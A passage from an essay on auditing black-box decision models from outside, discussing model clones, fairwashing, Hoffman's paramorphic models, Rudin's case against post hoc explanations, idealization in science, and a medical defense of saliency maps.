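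A company could also deceive an outsider who builds their own clone by answering test queries with a fairer model than the one it uses for customers. According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023), an auditor can't detect fairwashing without an outside reference. The paper proposes adding a second, trusted source of data. For a lender, that source might be letters that real applicants received.

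### Paramorphic models of clinicians

Psychologists considered what a copy of someone's judgments can show long before anyone cloned a neural network. In a 1960 paper, *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, Paul Hoffman discussed linear formulas that predict a clinician's judgments from a weighted sum of the patient's test scores. Such a formula may predict the judgments well, but that doesn't mean the clinician adds up weighted scores.

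Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different crystal structures, as calcite and aragonite do. A paramorphic model reproduces a person's judgments, but not necessarily by the process the person used.

An outsider's clone is paramorphic in the same sense, but the outsider can test the model more thoroughly than a psychologist can test a clinician. Patients' test scores tend to rise and fall together, so several sets of weights can predict a clinician's judgments about equally well. A clinician will judge only so many invented patients, while an outsider can send a model a million queries that vary each input separately. Even then, the outsider doesn't learn the model's procedure, as with the two lending programs.

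### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that a clone's explanations of the original "must be wrong". If a clone matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so a useful clone must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one case in ten, people can't trust it or the model it explains. It may also use different inputs from the original. Rudin recommends calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

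The alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start. Rudin argues that this doesn't usually reduce accuracy, at least for data with meaningful inputs. One example is a rule list that predicts another arrest within two years for male defendants aged 18 to 20, for defendants aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for any defendant with more than three. It is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model does equally well, or at least making companies report how accurate the interpretable models are.

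The first argument is much weaker for an outsider. A perfect clone would make the original unnecessary for the lender, but the lender may keep using the original, and applicants would still want to know what it does. A clone also doesn't have to be wrong if the original is simple but secret. Rudin counts such models as black boxes too, and Tan and colleagues' clone recovered the exact weights of a published police formula without access to them.

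The objection that the clone disagrees with the original in one case in ten is more serious, but an outsider with query access can send any applicant's details to both models and should offer no explanation from the clone where they disagree. Rudin's point that the clone may use different inputs from the original is the hardest to answer, because high fidelity doesn't show that the inputs are the same, and an outsider has to test them one by one. The proposed change of name has no drawbacks, and an outsider has good reason to adopt it.

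Outsiders can't replace the lender's model, but they can sometimes act on Rudin's alternative. If they have records of who repaid, they could train an interpretable competing model and show that it is equally accurate. That would be a good argument for making the lender switch, but applicants still wouldn't learn how the current model treats them.

### Models that are useful although false

Some philosophers reply that science also relies on models that are false in places. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, yet it explains why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Such deliberate simplifications are called *idealizations*. On this view, a clone can give people real understanding even if it doesn't match the original everywhere or follow the same procedure.

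The comparison with the gas law is a good answer to the claim that any error makes a clone worthless. But physicists know what the gas law leaves out and have measured when it fails, for example at very high pressure. An outsider can use invented queries to find where a clone fails, but may not know how often real applicants resemble the queries it fails on.

Whether an omission is harmless also depends on the question. A clone that leaves out sex might be a good idealization for someone who wants to know how debt affects approval, but it would be useless to someone investigating sex discrimination. The law students' favorite clone left out the information they most needed.

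### A defense from medicine

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) argues that an explanation can help doctors even if it doesn't reproduce a system's reasoning. It cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays with help from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher when they also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the system. The maps helped them follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

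Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge opposing evidence. In one experiment, people reported similar trust whether an explanation was real or contained no information. In others, explanations made people rely too much on the system or led to worse decisions overall. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human experts' explanations can also be biased and don't always describe how the experts reached their conclusions, yet doctors rely on them. They suggest safeguards, such as making doctors record their own judgment first or showing them several explanations.

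Much of this defense doesn't carry over to an outsider. Saliency maps aren't clones, and making them requires access to the neural network. The radiologists could also see the X-ray and use their expertise to reject a bad answer. Success meant finding more lesions, which an explanation can help with even if it is wrong about the system, whereas an auditor needs it to be right. Hatherley and colleagues also recommend combining explanations with information about a system's design, training data and known weaknesses, which the outsider lacks.

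Two of their points do apply. Showing several explanations fits the advice to report every clone that matches equally well, and would have helped the law students. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output changes when its input changes. They regard this as a kind of causal understanding, and an outsider can measure it directly. The outsider could give readers a clone, ask them to predict the lender's decisions on pairs of applications that differ in one detail, and check the predictions by sending those applications to the lender's model. Comparing these readers with a control group that had no clone would show how much the clone taught them.
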